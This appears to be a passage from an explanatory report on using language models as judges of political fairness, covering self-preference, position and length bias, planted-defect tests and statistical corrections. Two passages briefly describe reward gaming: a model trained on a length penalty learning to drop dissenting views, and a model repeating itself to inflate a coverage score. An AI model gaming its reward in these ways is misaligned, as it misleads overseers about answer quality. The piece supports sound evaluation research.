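In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that panel composition changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes, compared with a panel that balanced four families of older open-weight models. Their panels differed by model family, not politics, but a developer who reports only the panel's verdict would hide the effect of either.

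A panel of judges adds little to some measurements. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested how far loaded terms and premises move a model's stance by subtracting its average stance under one side's wording from its average under the other's. The main analysis used the median of three judges. Using each judge alone gave 60 estimates, all in the same direction. This is expected, because subtraction removes any lean that shifts both averages equally. A statistic that depended on a threshold varied more with the choice of judge, because a uniform shift can still push scores across the threshold.

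A developer could also instruct one model to judge as a liberal and then as a conservative. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) did something similar with simulated jurors, and the conservative ones generally rated offences as more severe than the liberal ones did. An assigned ideology can therefore change a model's judgments, but this doesn't show that a simulated conservative would flag the same unfair remarks about motorists as a real one. To find out, the developer would have to compare the model's grades with those of real conservatives.

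### What remains after the names are gone?

Blinding means hiding from the judge who wrote or said something. It works well against the effect that Germani and Spitale found, because a judge can't react to a nationality that isn't in the prompt. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, which summarises the published version of their study, recommends grading a text both with and without its source. If the score changes, the developer knows the source influenced it.

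Blinding can't hide the position that a text takes. An essay against the car ban is still clearly against it without the author's name, so a judge biased against that position can still mark it down. A small effect of blinding also doesn't prove that a judge is impartial. When Abboud and colleagues hid the names of the countries, the judges' scores fell only slightly, but the judges could still have been biased about the type of conduct described.

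Sometimes the judge also needs the information that blinding removes. Suppose a plumber tells a chatbot that the ban would make it impossible to reach customers, and the chatbot replies, "You could take the bus." That may look like a helpful suggestion if the occupation is hidden. But plumbers carry pipes and tools, so the reply ignores the objection, and a judge given the occupation should lower the answer's score for treatment of dissent. When the scores with and without the user's identity differ, a person has to decide whether the judge relied on a stereotype or a relevant fact.

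## Do judges favour their own family, the first answer or the longer one?

Even when a prompt doesn't name an answer's author, a judge may favour answers from its own model family because their style is familiar (now called self-preference). It may also favour an answer for its place in the prompt (position bias) or its length (verbosity bias). Zheng and colleagues reported all three biases in 2023, in the paper that established LLM-as-a-judge as a method. Each bias needs its own test, because a judge can do well on one and badly on another.

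### Self-preference or a better answer?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both used their own models to grade their own models, so self-preference could affect the scores they publish. But a judge may give its own family the highest scores because that family's answers are the best. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Surface*, criticise the usual measure of self-preference for ignoring this possibility. That measure is the average score a judge gives its own answers minus the average it gives other models' answers. The paper instead compares the judge's scores with "gold judgments", which stand in for the answers' actual quality. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, note that self-preference often seems to grow as models become more capable. The same pattern would appear if stronger models were unbiased but wrote better answers.

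Researchers have proposed two main causes of undeserved self-preference. One is that a model recognises its own writing. In *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (2024), Panickssery and colleagues trained models to be better or worse at picking out their own summaries, and the models' self-preference rose or fell accordingly.

The other is familiarity, as a judge may prefer text that is easy for it to predict. Awuni and colleagues measured how probable each answer's words were under the judge. On average, a word or piece of a word was about twice as probable when the answer came from the judge's own family. After they accounted for this, the statistical link between family and verdict was 61% weaker. They don't claim that familiarity caused 61% of the bias, since clear writing could be both easier to predict and better.

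### Four judges and four families

A table in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* shows how to separate self-preference from deserved scores. The researchers chose 50 pairs of subjects with similar roles on opposite sides of American politics, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. They gave each rated model the same requests about both subjects, such as "Argue that Barack Obama is good" and "Argue that Ronald Reagan is good", which produced 1,000 mirrored pairs per model.

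The judge checks both answers in a pair for unequal use of 38 manipulation techniques, such as scare quotes or hedging only the facts that help one side. It then rates the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. The tested model's sentiment consistency is the average rating over all pairs, as a percentage, and higher is better. This score measures how evenly the model treats the two sides, which is only part of procedural fairness.

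Four of the rated models also served as judges:

| Rated model | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | DeepSeek V4 Pro as judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.9 | 40.5 | 44.4 | 36.8 | 39.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.8 | 38.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 35.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.1 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.7 | 33.2 | 37.5 | 29.8 | 32.3 |
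| Average | 31.6 | 37.8 | 42.1 | 34.6 | 36.5 |

Gemini gave its own answers 37.9 and the other models' answers 26.8 to 33.1. This gap doesn't by itself show strong self-preference, because the other three judges also placed Gemini first or second. GPT-5.5 and Claude both gave Gemini's answers higher scores than Gemini did, but that doesn't show that Gemini underrates its own answers, since it was the strictest judge overall.

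The remedy is to allow for both the quality of the rated model and the strictness of the judge:

expected score = rated model's average + judge's average − overall average

For Gemini judging itself, the averages predict a score of 39.9 + 31.6 − 36.5 = 35.0. Gemini actually gave itself 37.9, about 2.9 points more. The paper doesn't make this calculation, but it reports the figures needed to do so for all four families. The second column below repeats the calculation with all eight models that the judges rated. The third uses the paper's other metric, helpfulness consistency, for which the judge scores how helpful each answer is.

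| Family | Sentiment, four rated models | Sentiment, eight rated models | Helpfulness, four rated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +2.9 | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| GPT | +1.5 | +1.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude | +0.6 | +1.5 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek | −0.5 | +0.7 | +3.4 |

The first column suggests self-preference in three of the four families, but the pattern changes in the other two columns. Adding four more rated models cuts Gemini's figure to 0.8 and makes DeepSeek's positive. On helpfulness, only DeepSeek clearly favours itself.

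Gemini's +2.9 also depends heavily on the 26.8 it gave GPT-5.5, which was about 3.6 points less than expected. This low score pulled down Gemini's average as a judge, making its score for itself look more generous. Gemini ranked GPT-5.5 seventh of the eight models, while the other three judges each ranked it fourth.

Large differences appear even without a family tie. With all eight models included, Gemini gave xAI's Grok 4.3 about 4.8 points more than expected, which exceeds every own-family figure for sentiment. Judges' preferences evidently differ for many reasons, and with one cell per family it is hard to isolate self-preference. Even if a judge reliably scored its own family higher than expected, that wouldn't prove the judge wrong. Claude might learn one idea of balanced wording in training, then both write and grade by it. Human raters would have to decide whether that idea was a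 good one.

### Stronger tests of self-preference

Awuni and colleagues used the same principle on a larger scale. They had judges from four open-weight families compare answers from every pair of those families on 194 prompts, in both orders. They then measured how much higher each family's answers scored with its own judge than with the others. The difference was 7.6 percentage points for both Qwen and Yi, 3.4 for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. The usual measure had made Qwen's judge appear to favour its own family by 16 points and Yi's judge look impartial, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's were the weakest.

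A human panel had also compared some of the answers, and controlling for its verdicts didn't shrink the effect. But the models are old, and the questions were general.

Earlier studies counted how often a judge picked its own answer when that answer was worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, that a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will do this about half the time without favouring itself. Their control replaces the judge's poor answer with another model's equally poor answer to the same question. If the judge picks that answer just as often, it was only guessing.

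With this control, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured in four earlier set-ups, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The remaining self-preference was spread unevenly. The table shows four sizes of Qwen 2.5 judging answers to open-ended requests, with a panel of three other models deciding which answer was worse.

| Judge | Average probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's equally poor answer |
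|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest judge had the worst raw score, but it was guessing. The largest made far fewer mistakes in its own favour, but the control accounted for less than half of them. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) likewise found that several leading models were good at telling answers apart and still strongly favoured their own. A developer can't assume that a more capable judge will be less biased towards itself.

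The task matters too. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested four models on revising text to meet requirements that a program can check, and found little or no self-preference. Contested questions have no such check, so a judge's taste may have more influence on them.

For judges in use in late 2026, the best figures come from Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. Five judges compared answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Han and Kim measured how much more each judge favoured a company's models than the human voters did, then compared the judge's own company with the others:

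| Judge | Extra support for its own company's models |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | +19.3 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | +17.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | +12.9 points |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | −3.9 points (could be chance) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | −13.6 points |

Three of the five judges favoured their own company's models, but Haiku did the opposite, and GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's models by 24.5 points more than voters did. A developer therefore can't predict which way a judge will err just by knowing who made it. The judges were compared with voters' preferences rather than with a correct answer. Voters placed Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine models, while the Opus and Sonnet judges placed it fourth, and the voters may have underrated it.

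### Does the first answer have an advantage?

Position bias is easier to isolate than self-preference because the developer can swap the order of two answers without changing their wording. If a judge prefers whichever answer about the car ban comes first, whether it is the fair one or the dismissive one, the order has decided the result. The cause is less clear, but Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* that models acquire preferences about layout and style early in training, which would explain why these biases are hard to remove.

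The benchmark JudgeBiasBench starts with pairs of answers that people have already compared. To test for position bias, it shows the judge each of 500 pairs twice, with the better answer first and then with the worse answer first. The main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that reversing the order overturns. The last column of the table gives the result of a similar test for length.

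| Judge | Correct when the better answer came first | Overturned by swapping the order | Overturned by changing the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83.0% | 52.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.4% | 45.8% | 41.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.6% | 25.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.6% | 9.6% | 11.2% |
| o4-mini | 79.6% | 9.1% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.4% | 7.9% | 22.5% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo looks more accurate than Claude in the first column only because it tends to pick the first answer, and in that column the better answer always came first. It was right in both orders for about 39% of pairs, compared with 72% for Claude. A developer who tested judges in only one order could easily have chosen the worse one. The measure detects only a preference for the first answer. A judge that favoured the second would tend to be wrong in the original order and right after the swap, which the measure doesn't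 penalise.

All six of these judges are from 2025 or earlier. The newer judges that Han and Kim tested did better than the older weak ones, but order still affected their verdicts. They were consistent across the two orders in between 78.5% (GPT-6 Luna) and 89.4% (Claude Opus 5.5) of comparisons. On Poli-Bias's harder task, the judge gave the same total in both orders less than half the time.

A judge can give a different verdict when the same prompt is repeated, so not every changed verdict comes from the order of the answers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. The flip rate, meaning the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict, averaged 13.6%. The verdict never changed for about three in ten questions, but the flip rate was over 20% for 28% of questions and reached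 56% for one. It can exceed 50% because the judge could also declare a tie. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time.

Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so the 13.6% may mix order effects with ordinary noise. He also reports that the first answer won the majority for 72% of questions with GPT-4o mini and 59% with GPT-4.1 mini, and only the 72% is statistically significant. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper uses "A" both for the first answer shown and for one particular answer. If A means a particular answer, the 72% may just reflect GPT-4o mini's preference for the answers labelled A.

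Han and Kim's data distinguish order bias from random variation more clearly. When they repeated 500 comparisons, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's combined verdict was the same every time. Yet its verdicts were inconsistent between the two answer orders on 14.2% of comparisons, so almost all of that inconsistency must come from the order. Running this judge ten times in a single order would produce ten matching verdicts and hide the bias.

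### What averaging the two orders hides

The standard remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results. An answer that wins both times gets a full point. If each answer wins once, each gets half a point, and the pair counts as a tie.

Averaging the scores from both orders stops either answer from gaining by its position, but it can't recover the verdict that an unbiased judge would have given. A judge that always picked the first answer would score every pair as equal, even a fair answer and a dismissive one. The developer might then conclude that the rated models are equally fair, when the judge hadn't distinguished between them. To avoid this, the developer should report how often the verdict reversed when the order was swapped, as well as the averaged score.

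A high reversal rate can also show that random noise isn't the explanation. Suppose a judge really prefers one answer but picks it only with probability *p* each time, regardless of order. The chance that its two verdicts disagree is

2*p*(1 − *p*)

which is never more than 50%. Awuni and colleagues' Gemma judge reversed on 78.8% of pairs, so the order must have influenced it. If a judge ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability *q*, its verdicts disagree with probability

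*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

and 78.8% corresponds to a *q* of about 0.88. Below 50%, the reversal rate alone can't distinguish a mild position bias from noise.

Averaging across both answer orders can also make a judge with strong position bias look less biased towards its own family than it is. Across Awuni and colleagues' four judges, the verdict reversed on 55.4% of pairs when the answers were swapped. These pairs were counted as ties, which removed any self-preference in those verdicts from the results. On the pairs where the judge chose the same answer both times, the average advantage for its own family was 21.1 points, compared with 6.7 overall. The higher figure isn't a better estimate, because the consistent pairs are a selected group and come disproportionately from the steadier judges.

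### Longer answers and fuller answers

Length is the hardest of the three biases to handle, because on contested questions a longer answer is often fairer. The fair answer about the car ban has 100 words and the empty answer has 27. Most of the extra words are about what the two sides want and why. A judge should reward that content rather than the length itself.

The length test in JudgeBiasBench is designed to separate length from quality. Zhou and colleagues had a model rewrite each pair to make the worse answer longer and the better answer shorter, while changing the content as little as possible. They then kept only the pairs in which a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still preferred the better answer. This guards against rewrites that changed the quality, but it also removes pairs in which the extra length misled Gemini, so the remaining 291 pairs may be easier than average.

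o4-mini changed 30.5% of its correct verdicts when the length of the answers changed, over three times as many as when their order changed. Kimi K2 changed more verdicts in response to order than to length. A developer who has dealt with one bias therefore can't assume that the other is small.

Deducting marks for every extra word to correct for length bias would be harmful on contested questions. The sentence in the fair answer that gives the opponents' case has 23 words, so deleting it would remove nearly a quarter of the penalty. A model trained on such a score would learn to leave out dissenting views, starting with those that take longest to explain.

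Telling the judge to penalise only wordiness might not help either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared judges' and people's ratings of how verbose models' answers were. The judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the answers' length, and the people's had a correlation of 0.44. People apparently distinguish long answers from long-winded ones, and a judge that doesn't would penalise length even when told to penalise only wordiness.

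A more precise test uses control answers in which length and content change separately. Take the point about shops in the fair answer:

| Version | Text | Words | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "shops may lose customers who live far from a bus route" | 11 | 1 |
| Padded | "it is also worth bearing in mind that shops may, as a result, lose customers who happen to live far from a bus route" | 24 | 1 |
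| Fuller | "shops may lose customers who live far from a bus route and struggle to get deliveries by van" | 18 | 2 |

The original and padded versions should get the same score for acknowledging disagreement and giving reasons. The fuller version should score at least as high, and higher if the rubric gives credit for a second reason. The fuller version is shorter than the padded one, so a judge that rewards length alone will wrongly rank the padded version above it. A judge that penalises length may wrongly rank the original above the fuller version. The test can therefore detect a bias for or against length, which is useful because a developer who has told a judge to ignore length may have overcorrected.

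The developer should pad both sides of the answer equally, because a judge could reasonably treat extra space for the opponents' case alone as a change in emphasis. People should also read the versions before the test to confirm that the padding adds no content. "As a result" is harmless here but could add a causal claim elsewhere.

This test can detect a smaller length bias than JudgeBiasBench can. In JudgeBiasBench, a verdict changed only if length outweighed a real difference in quality. Because the content is equal in this test, even a slight preference for longer text should raise the longer versions' average score, given enough answers.

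### When two providers' judges agree

Han and Kim tested how well a developer without human ratings could catch these biases by using a second judge from another company. They registered their hypotheses in advance and had five judges from three companies compare the answers from 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes, showing each pair of answers in both orders. For 23 pairs of models, the human votes clearly favoured one model. In the main analysis, they checked whether three inexpensive judges, one from each company, reached the same conclusions.

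| Judges | Conclusions reached, out of 23 | Matched the human result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

Precision is the share of conclusions that match the human result. It averaged 0.804 for single judges and 0.902 when two judges had to agree. All of the improvement came from rejecting Luna's mistakes. Each of the other two judges was more precise alone than when paired with Luna. Requiring Luna's agreement also left 15 of the 23 pairs without a conclusion.

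Pairing Haiku with Flash-Lite did not help, because both got the same single conclusion wrong. Luna's poor result may not be typical, since Han and Kim ran it with reasoning switched off. They also dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results, and say the reasons were logistical.

On individual answers, when all three judges picked a winner, all three disagreed with the human voter 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. Part of the excess probably comes from the voters, because each comparison had only one vote and a careless vote makes every good judge disagree with it. Han and Kim describe a separate test by the Arena Team in which the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time when twelve judges picked the same answer.

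*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* points out that reversing the order and adding judges address differences among judges but not biases they all share. If both judges reward length, they will agree that the padded answer about shops is better.

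## How can a judge be tested and its scores corrected?

To find a bias that all judges share, a developer needs both human labels and answers with known faults. It makes sense to start with the faulty answers, because they are easy to write and a judge that misses a planted insult isn't worth the cost of a human study.

### Plant one defect at a time

The developer starts from an answer that people on both sides accept as fair, such as the fair answer about the car ban, and makes copies with one change each.

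| Control answer | Change to the fair answer | Score that should fall |
|---|---|---|
| View deleted | remove the sentence that gives the opponents' case | acknowledgement of disagreement |
| Reason removed | replace "who live far from a bus route" with "if the council goes ahead with this" | reason-giving, opponents' side |
| Insult added | add "These objections are excuses from people who are too lazy to walk" | treatment of dissent |
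| Harmless addition | add "The council will also have to decide when any ban would begin" | none |

The replacement phrase and the original have seven words each, and the insult and the harmless sentence have twelve each, so length can't explain a drop in those scores. Deleting the opponents' case does shorten the answer, so the developer should fill the gap with neutral sentences. The deletion also removes the opponents' reasons, so the rubric should score each side's reasons separately and allow "nothing to grade".

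The judge fails if the target score doesn't fall, if the harmless sentence lowers scores about as often as the defects do, or if the insult lowers the score for reason-giving.

One question is too few to test a judge. If a judge catches the planted insult in 45 of 50 questions, its measured detection rate is 90%, but its true rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. The developer should set the pass mark before seeing the results, and people who didn't write the controls should confirm that each one has the property it is supposed to have. PoliticsBench used a "balanced" control that its researchers labelled themselves, so it remains unconfirmed whether the control was balanced.

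Planted defects are usually more obvious than real ones, so the detection rate probably overstates how well the judge detects real defects. Adding milder defects, such as "may not want to give up a convenience", gives a better idea of how subtle a defect the judge can detect.

A rubric can also be overfitted to the controls. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of building pointwise judges, using persuasive essays, biology answers and attempts to make models misbehave. Automatic prompt optimisation did poorly and often overfitted to the synthetic examples used for tuning. A developer who rewrites the rubric after every failure can cause the same overfitting by hand. Setting aside half the questions until the rubric is final guards against this.

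### Exchange the sides

The tester then writes a mirrored version of every control. For the car ban, the mirrored fair answer states both cases and concludes that the centre should stay open to cars. The mirrored deletion removes the supporters' case, and the mirrored insult targets the supporters. Using the same words for both sides, such as "excuses from people who are too lazy to think", avoids an argument about which insult is worse.

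The judge fails if it deducts more points for the same defect when it hurts one political side than when it hurts the other. Suppose that, over 50 topics, it deducts an average of 3.2 points for an insult to the liberal side and 2.6 for an insult to the conservative side. If the gap varies by about 1.5 points from topic to topic, chance would rarely produce an average gap above 0.4, so a gap of 0.6 is a failure. A judge that compares two answers should also see every pair in both orders.

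This test is unsuitable for topics on which the evidence clearly favours one side, because the mirrored answer would be less accurate than the original and a good judge might score it lower for that reason.

### Reword the rubric

A judge should give much the same grades when the rubric is reworded without changing its meaning. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models, using judge prompts for six kinds of task. A model wrote four rewordings of each prompt. For example, one version has the judge decide whether a response is "understandable", and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". The table shows agreement measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of ratings.

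| Comparison | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Judges, same prompt five times | 0.89 |
| People, reworded instructions | 0.80 |
| Judges, reworded: does the answer stick to the evidence? | 0.69 |
| Judges, reworded: is the answer correct? | 0.47 |
| Judges, reworded: is the reply in a dialogue good? | 0.26 |

The paper's text gives an overall figure of 0.24 for reworded prompts, but its results by model and task average 0.40. Either way, rewording changed far more grades than repetition did. The comparison with people is less certain because Subasic and colleagues describe the human figures as normalised to a scale from 0 to 1. If they rescaled kappa, which can be negative, this would have inflated the human figure.

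Some of the changed grades may also be legitimate. "Clear and easy to comprehend" is a higher standard than "understandable", and annotators rated how far the paired prompts required the same task at an average of 76 out of 100. The judges were older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and none of the tasks was political. Still, a rubric for treatment of dissent uses many words like "dismissive" and "disrespectful", which are at least as open to interpretation.

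Rewording the judge's prompt can also change which model ranks first. When a judge graded four models on factual questions, 43% of their rank positions changed between prompts, and the top model changed under three of the four rewordings. On one set of dialogues, the ranking never changed. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the kappas, which were higher for correctness than for dialogue. Perhaps the four models were nearly tied on facts, so small changes in the grades reordered them. A developer who wants to publish a ranking has to test whether the ranking itself changes when the prompt is reworded.

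Averaging the grades from all five wordings of the prompt raised their correlation with human ratings on three datasets, from 0.42–0.49 with the original wording to 0.54–0.55. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from judging each answer five times, whatever the wording. They recommend keeping a grade only when more than half of the wordings produce it, which gave correlations of up to 0.63. But on scales with more than two points, about 41% of answers had no majority grade. If those are the borderline answers, leaving them out would remove the cases that people most need to read.

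For the car ban, the developer would write at least four rewordings of the rubric, have people from both sides confirm that the meaning is the same, and run the original several times as a baseline. The judge fails if rewording changes clearly more verdicts than repetition does, or if it stops detecting a planted defect under any of the wordings.

### The same scores, different verdicts

Two judges can pass every test so far, give the same scores on all three criteria, and still disagree about which answer is better because they weight the criteria differently. In the earlier scoring example, the dismissive answer beat the empty one 8 to 5. If treatment of dissent counts three times as much as each of the other criteria, the empty answer wins 13 to 8.

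Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with general questions in *JudgeProfile*. They had 21 judges compare the two answers in each of 50,013 pairs, both overall and on 87 named attributes such as clarity, detail and factual accuracy. When two judges chose different overall winners, they still agreed on an average of 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. That average covers only the steadiest judgments. It excludes two judges with severe position bias, and it counts only comparisons on which each judge gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the order of the two answers was swapped.

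Agreement is also weaker than average on some important attributes. Judges who chose different winners agreed 91.5% of the time about which answer was more harmful but only 64.2% of the time about which was more factually accurate, so some of their disputes over the winner were about the facts.

A stricter comparison isolates how much weight each judge gives the attributes. Cao and colleagues looked at cases in which two judges had given steady answers on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on every one. The judges still picked different winners 14.5% of the time. Judges who agree on the named attributes are more likely to agree on the verdict, but they don't always do so.

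The remedy is to set each attribute's weight explicitly instead of leaving it to the judge. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and learned new weights from reference labels, which raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. On three datasets, the gains levelled off after 128 to 256 labels. For three of four judges, naming six attributes in the prompt was less effective than reweighting the same six, evidently because a list of criteria doesn't specify how much each one counts. For the fourth judge, the two methods were about equally effective.

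Dev and colleagues offer some evidence against splitting a grade into smaller criteria. A single rubric for the whole answer cut the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline judges, while splitting the grade did consistently worse. But they were trying to reproduce one overall expert grade. A developer who wants to know whether an answer insults motorists needs a separate score for that, even if splitting the grade makes the total less accurate.

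Weights for procedural fairness learned from a panel mostly of the ban's supporters would reproduce the supporters' priorities. One alternative is to drop the total score and pass an answer only if it reaches a minimum on every criterion. The empty and dismissive answers would then both fail, and nobody would have to decide how much reason-giving makes up for an insult.

### Ask people from each side

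Tests with planted defects show what a judge can detect, but not how it performs on answers written by the model being rated. To measure that, the developer has people from each side label a random sample of real answers without seeing the judge's grades. The judge fails if it misses a larger share of the faults reported by one side than by the other, by a margin set in advance.

A random sample may contain few unfair answers. If 8% of a model's answers are unfair, a sample of 200 labelled answers will include about 16 unfair ones. A judge that catches 11 of the 16 has an estimated specificity of 0.69, but the true value could be from about 0.44 to 0.86. The developer can look for more unfair answers among those that the judge failed or that two judges disagreed on. But people must also label some of the answers that the judge passed, and the calculation must allow for the uneven sampling.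 Otherwise the judge will seem to catch more unfair answers than it does.

Raters may find it easier to compare two answers than to score one. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, used comparisons to check how language models judge political slant. They had 22 models place 23,228 arguments from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right). For 934 pairs drawn from 100 of the arguments, three people then said which argument was more left-wing and three said which was more right-wing. A statistical model turned each set of choices into a ranking.

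The two human rankings agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89, compared with only 0.31 when people labelled single arguments as political or not. Robinson and colleagues take this as support for comparisons, but the 0.31 measures agreement between individuals on a yes-or-no question, while the 0.89 measures agreement between two rankings that each combine thousands of choices. All three raters gave the same label to 48.5% of the single arguments, but to only 22.5% to 27.9% of the pairs, which had a third option, "equal", and often came from the same part of the scale. Individual comparisons were therefore noisy, and combining them made the rankings reliable.

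Agreement between the models' rankings and the combined human ranking ranged from an alpha of 0.52 to 0.80. The paper's headline figure of 0.86 is for the best model, on only the pairs where both the people and a group of models were confident. A judge in regular use has to grade the other pairs too.

The method would be easy to apply here. Half the raters could choose which of two answers treats opponents of the ban better, and the other half could choose which treats them worse. Robinson and colleagues cite a target of *n* ln *n* comparisons for *n* items, so 100 answers would need about 460 comparisons instead of all 4,950 possible pairs. A ranking doesn't show which answers are fair enough, though, so the corrections below still need pass-or-fail labels.

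### Correct a pass rate for known errors

Once people have labelled enough answers, the developer can estimate how far the judge's mistakes distort its pass rate. The judge passes most fair answers and some unfair ones, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

where sensitivity is the share of fair answers that the judge passes and specificity is the share of unfair answers that it fails. Solving for the true rate gives

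true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

In an invented example, a judge passes 92% of model A's answers and 88% of model B's. Its sensitivity is 0.95 for both.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 92% | 88% |
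| Corrected, with specificity 0.70 for both | 95.4% | 89.2% |
| Corrected, with specificity 0.30 for A and 0.90 for B | 88.0% | 91.8% |

For model A, the middle row is (0.92 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.62 ÷ 0.65. Using the same error rates for both models changes the figures but keeps A ahead. In the last row, A falls behind.

The judge's specificity could differ this much between the two models. It will catch nearly all of model B's unfair answers if they call motorists lazy, but miss most of model A's if they politely hint at selfish motives. Self-preference could have the same effect if A belongs to the judge's own family. The developer therefore has to measure the error rates separately for each rated model, on answers that model wrote itself. Rates measured on planted defects, or on a different model, could shift the corrected scores in the wrong direction.

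The correction also increases uncertainty. With 1,000 graded answers, a pass rate of 92% has a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Dividing by 0.25, as in the last row for model A, raises that margin to 6.7 points, more than the gap between the two models. If sensitivity and specificity add to 1, the judge passes fair and unfair answers at the same rate, the denominator is zero, and no correction is possible.

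Errors in estimating sensitivity affect the corrected rate more than errors in estimating specificity here, because most of the answers are fair. Increasing the specificity for model A from 0.60 to 0.80 raises its corrected rate only from 94.5% to 96.0%. Increasing the sensitivity from 0.93 to 0.97 lowers the corrected rate from 98.4% to 92.5%. Estimating sensitivity to within two points takes about 460 labelled fair answers per model.

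### Correct with a random sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the pass rate without estimating the error rates. The judge grades a large set of a model's answers. People label a smaller random sample of answers from the same model, and the judge grades that sample too. Then

corrected rate = judge's rate on the large set + (people's rate − judge's rate, both on the sample)

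Suppose the judge passes 92% of 2,000 answers. On a separate sample of 200, it passes 91% and people pass 84%. The judge is too lenient by 7 points on that sample, so the corrected rate for the 2,000 answers is 85%.

A judge has to agree with people very closely on single answers before it can replace much of their labelling. If they disagree on 26 of the 200 answers, with the judge too lenient on 20 and too strict on 6, the margin of error is about 5.0 points, compared with 5.1 for the human labels alone, so the judge's 2,000 extra grades barely improve precision. If they disagree on only 18, with the judge too lenient on 16 and too strict on 2, the margin falls to 4.2 points, about what 290 human labels would give.

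Each rated model needs its own random sample. Control answers can't replace it because they don't represent what the model usually writes. The corrected rate also depends on who rates the sample. If supporters of the ban pass 88% of the sample and opponents pass 75%, the corrected rates are 89% and 76%. The developer should report both.

### Could the judge replace a rater?

Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed the alternative annotator test in 2025 to decide whether a judge is good enough to replace a human rater. It requires at least three people who have labelled the same answers. The developer leaves out each person in turn and checks, answer by answer, whether the judge's label or that person's label fits the remaining raters better. Because a judge is cheaper than a human rater, it gets an allowance, such as 10 percentage points. The judge passes if a statistical test,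 with that allowance included, favours it over at least half of the people.

This is a better standard than raw agreement because it compares the judge with what people achieve, but it can reward a judge for copying the majority. In the earlier panel, eight supporters and two opponents split on 20 of 100 answers. A judge that always copies the supporters gives the same labels as any supporter the developer leaves out, so the two score the same. When the developer leaves out an opponent, the judge agrees with more of the remaining panel than that person does on all 20 disputed answers. The judge therefore matches or beats all ten people, even though it passes every answer that only the opponents consider unfair.

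Running the test again with a panel of only opponents reveals the problem. Each opponent agrees with the others on all 100 answers, but the judge agrees with them on only 80. That 20-point shortfall is twice the allowance, so the judge fails. A developer would need at least three raters from each side to run both versions.

### When the grade becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* used this method to train small models to cover more views. Each question came with a list of views that a model had generated and people had reviewed. Most of the score depended on how many of those views the answer matched. A smaller part depended on whether the answer's points were distinct, so that a model couldn't score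 well by repeating itself, and the rest was for correct formatting.

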